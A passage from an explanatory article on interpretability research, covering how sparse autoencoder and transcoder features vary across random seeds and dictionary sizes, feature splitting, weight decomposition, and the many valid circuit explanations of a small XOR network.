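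For an MLP block in Pythia 160M, the two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For a block in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia features appeared in only one run. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a feature with a clear meaning may still not appear in another run.

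Agreement also depended on the settings, falling with larger dictionaries (the sets of features an autoencoder learns) and rising with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with a penalty on total activation than for the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

When a feature doesn't reappear in a second run, that run may have missed something, or it may have divided the same region of activations along different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this using 96 TopK autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The study used that ratio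 because unstable features are active less often.

The unstable features also seem to occupy a similar region in every run. A classifier trained to recognise their directions in one run worked about as well on another. Comparing the regions directly is less informative, because each has an effective dimension of around 60% of the layer's, and two unrelated regions of that size would also overlap a lot. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar contrast in networks that solve physics equations. Matched features had an average cosine of only about 0.35, but by one measure their causal effects stayed about as localised when the researchers retrained the networks.

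A feature's stability can sometimes be predicted without many runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim and Dasari (2026) predict it from six statistics of a single TopK run. The best predictor is how crowded the region around a feature is, and features in denser regions are more likely to reappear. This may be partly because features are matched by cosine similarity, and a crowded region offers more chances of a close match.

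### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, a feature for base64 (a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols) became three features in a larger autoencoder: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

A larger dictionary can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one could learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one to represent the blue square.

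Training favours the nine combined features even if the network treats colour and shape separately. Let "blue" and "square" be directions of length 1 at right angles, and let a blue square be their sum. The two separate features each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature of length 1 pointing halfway between them needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. The combined feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty if training penalises total activation, and it counts as one active feature instead of two if training limits their number.

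The choice affects how a researcher interprets a lesion. Removing a "blue" component affects blue squares, circles and triangles, while removing a "blue square" component affects mainly blue squares. A researcher could count either six or nine specific components in the same network.

### Adding features and taking them apart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size gives a *canonical* set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that its features don't break down into simpler ones.

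Leask and colleagues test completeness by *stitching*, which moves features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If adding a feature reduces the smaller one's reconstruction error, the feature carries information that was missing. If the error increases, the smaller autoencoder probably already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they count a feature as novel if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller autoencoder is below 0.7.

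Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small. By this rule, 657 of the larger dictionary's features were novel, including one that responded to "make sure" and had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Adding the novel features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error was about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so information missing from the smaller dictionary accounts for roughly half of the difference. The number of novel features depends on the cutoff, which was set at 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

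To test whether features can be split into smaller parts, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the first one's feature directions. This *meta-autoencoder* had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 original features. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

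The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, so some features in large dictionaries seem to be combinations of features in small ones. But the parts explain only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something that they don't. The network could also use a combination as a unit. For example, it might retrieve facts about Einstein only when all the parts are present, just as y = h1·h2 is nonzero only when both inputs are.

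In Leask and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 autoencoders, size mattered more than the random seed, and 94% of features had a close match between autoencoders of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute high match rates like this to smaller dictionaries and to the older type of autoencoder, which penalises total activation.

### Capacity and seeds in weight decomposition

VPD should be less likely to split one general mechanism into narrow pieces that duplicate it, because its random and adversarial masks should expose those pieces, just as they expose a lookup table.

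Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many pieces as in their main decomposition. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces stayed live, meaning they were active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. By contrast, the number of live features in transcoders grew roughly in line with dictionary size, though the researchers tried only two sizes, about 4,000 and 32,000.

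Splitting can also be tested directly by matching the write directions of features or pieces from small and large decompositions. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the larger one. For VPD, only 2.7% of the pieces at half the main capacity had more than one match at four times the main capacity.

The steady number of pieces is good evidence that VPD doesn't split pieces just because it has room for more, but it doesn't show that different runs find the same pieces. The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence against splitting, because VPD pieces from different runs tend not to be very similar, and a piece with no match can't have two.

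Runs with different seeds can find different components. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this by matching each feature or piece in one run to the most similar one in another, then averaging the cosine similarities.

| Compared across seeds | Average highest cosine |
|---|---|
| Transcoder features, trained to match each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Transcoder features, trained to match the final output | 0.44 |
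| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| Whole VPD pieces | 0.28 |
| Whole VPD pieces before training | 0.01 |

Whole pieces score lower because a rank-one piece matches another only if both its read and write directions match. The cosine between two such pieces is the product of the cosines for those directions, so two cosines of 0.5 give 0.25. Grouping the pieces into larger components raised the score only to 0.32.

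VPD's components repeat slightly better than those of the transcoders that are also trained on the final output. But the transcoders trained the usual way, on each layer's activations, repeat much better than either. Repeatability and resistance to splitting are therefore separate properties.

Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be no single correct decomposition. Training may find good networks easily because many different solutions work well, and there could similarly be many equally faithful ways to divide the weights. They want different seeds to agree, but consider faithfulness more important. However, VPD falls short of its own strict standard under a long adversarial search, so some of the differences between runs could come from imperfect decompositions rather than from several perfect ones.

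### Transcoder features that match neurons

Another way to check a method is to see whether its components match something already in the network. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for transcoder features that match single neurons. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity to the same neuron's above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. They treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units.

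In 13 public transcoders, such features were a minority of the dictionary but typically made up about half of all feature activations in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds for one late layer of Gemma 3 4B to see which features repeat.

| Features in the transcoder | Recur with another seed | Match a neuron | Both |
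|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

The share of recurring features that match a neuron falls from 78% in the smallest transcoder to 48% in the largest. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of recurring features, to 22,000, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately.

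The architecture defines the neurons, so we learn nothing from finding the same ones in every decomposition. Transcoders find them too, which is more informative because a transcoder starts from random directions and learns only from the block's inputs and outputs.

Neuron features also match the block's computation more closely than the transcoder's other features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the *Jacobians* of the transcoder and the block, which list how much each output changes for a small change in each input. The transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 is perfect alignment. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, while all its other features together reached only about 0.05. In a transcoder for Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of features that match known arithmetic neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

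Some of the disagreement between seeds may arise because some features stay partly aligned with their random starting directions. In the TopK transcoders, features that didn't match neurons had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, compared with near zero for features that did. But in a JumpReLU transcoder, most live features moved well away from their starting directions whether or not they matched a neuron, so this explanation may not apply to every method.

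This does not make single neurons the right components for every purpose. A neuron's strongest activations can have one clear meaning while its weaker ones have several. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active, and the transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into cleaner features for the colour. Transcoders also had features for many specific two-word phrases. In 75.6% of 1,500 cases, the example that activated the best transcoder feature most strongly contained the right phrase, which almost never happened with neurons. It is uncertain whether the network itself uses these extra features as units.

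### Many explanations of one small network

Runs could also disagree because of poor searches. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ruled this out by studying a network small enough that they could check every circuit. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. An explanation counted as valid if these operations fitted the neurons' activations throughout the circuit. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid explanations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

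One neuron can show why there are so many. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | 1 if above 0.5 | 1 if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. Both labels fit unless the rest of the circuit rules one out.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could carry out their steps. They tested each match by swapping in activations from other inputs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total, so more than one explanation can pass the same causal test.

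As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several operations at once reduced the number, but the decrease was no longer significant beyond four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the number of different explanations. A perfect circuit can stay perfect when a connection that makes no difference is added, and each version is counted separately. The circuit test also removed everything outside the circuit at once, and faithfulness depends on how those parts are ablated, as it does for larger circuits. Stricter tests would probably reject some of the 85. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

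It is unclear how far this applies to language models. They perform many more tasks, which limits the possible explanations, but they also have far more parts, and no one can list all their circuits. Li and Subramani found that in language models, too, the method matters: the proportion of parts shared by different tasks' circuits depended on the attribution method and was lower with RelP, at 11–31%.

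### Several valid divisions, or none that is privileged

One response is to accept several divisions and choose among them according to purpose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. On this view, an explanation of a network is good if it lets researchers predict and control what the network does.

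This works well for differences in size. Simon's matrix also gives larger or smaller parts depending on ε, and molecules are real even though they consist of atoms. A broad feature for colour and a narrow one for blue squares can both be useful if researchers can explain how they are related.

Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same purpose, so purpose can't explain why one finds a feature and the other doesn't. For features that only some runs find, it is more reasonable to conclude that no particular set of directions is privileged. This conclusion doesn't extend to the many features that recur in almost every run, which in GPT-2 are the ones whose removal does the most damage.

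Whether two functions are separable may not depend on which features researchers choose, because removing a whole subspace has the same effect whichever directions they use to describe it. Two runs could therefore find entirely different features in the same subspace, and removing it could still harm one task and spare another. Researchers could test this by matching groups of features between runs, removing each group from the same network, and comparing which tasks fail. If the same tasks failed each time, the separation would be repeatable even if the individual features were not.
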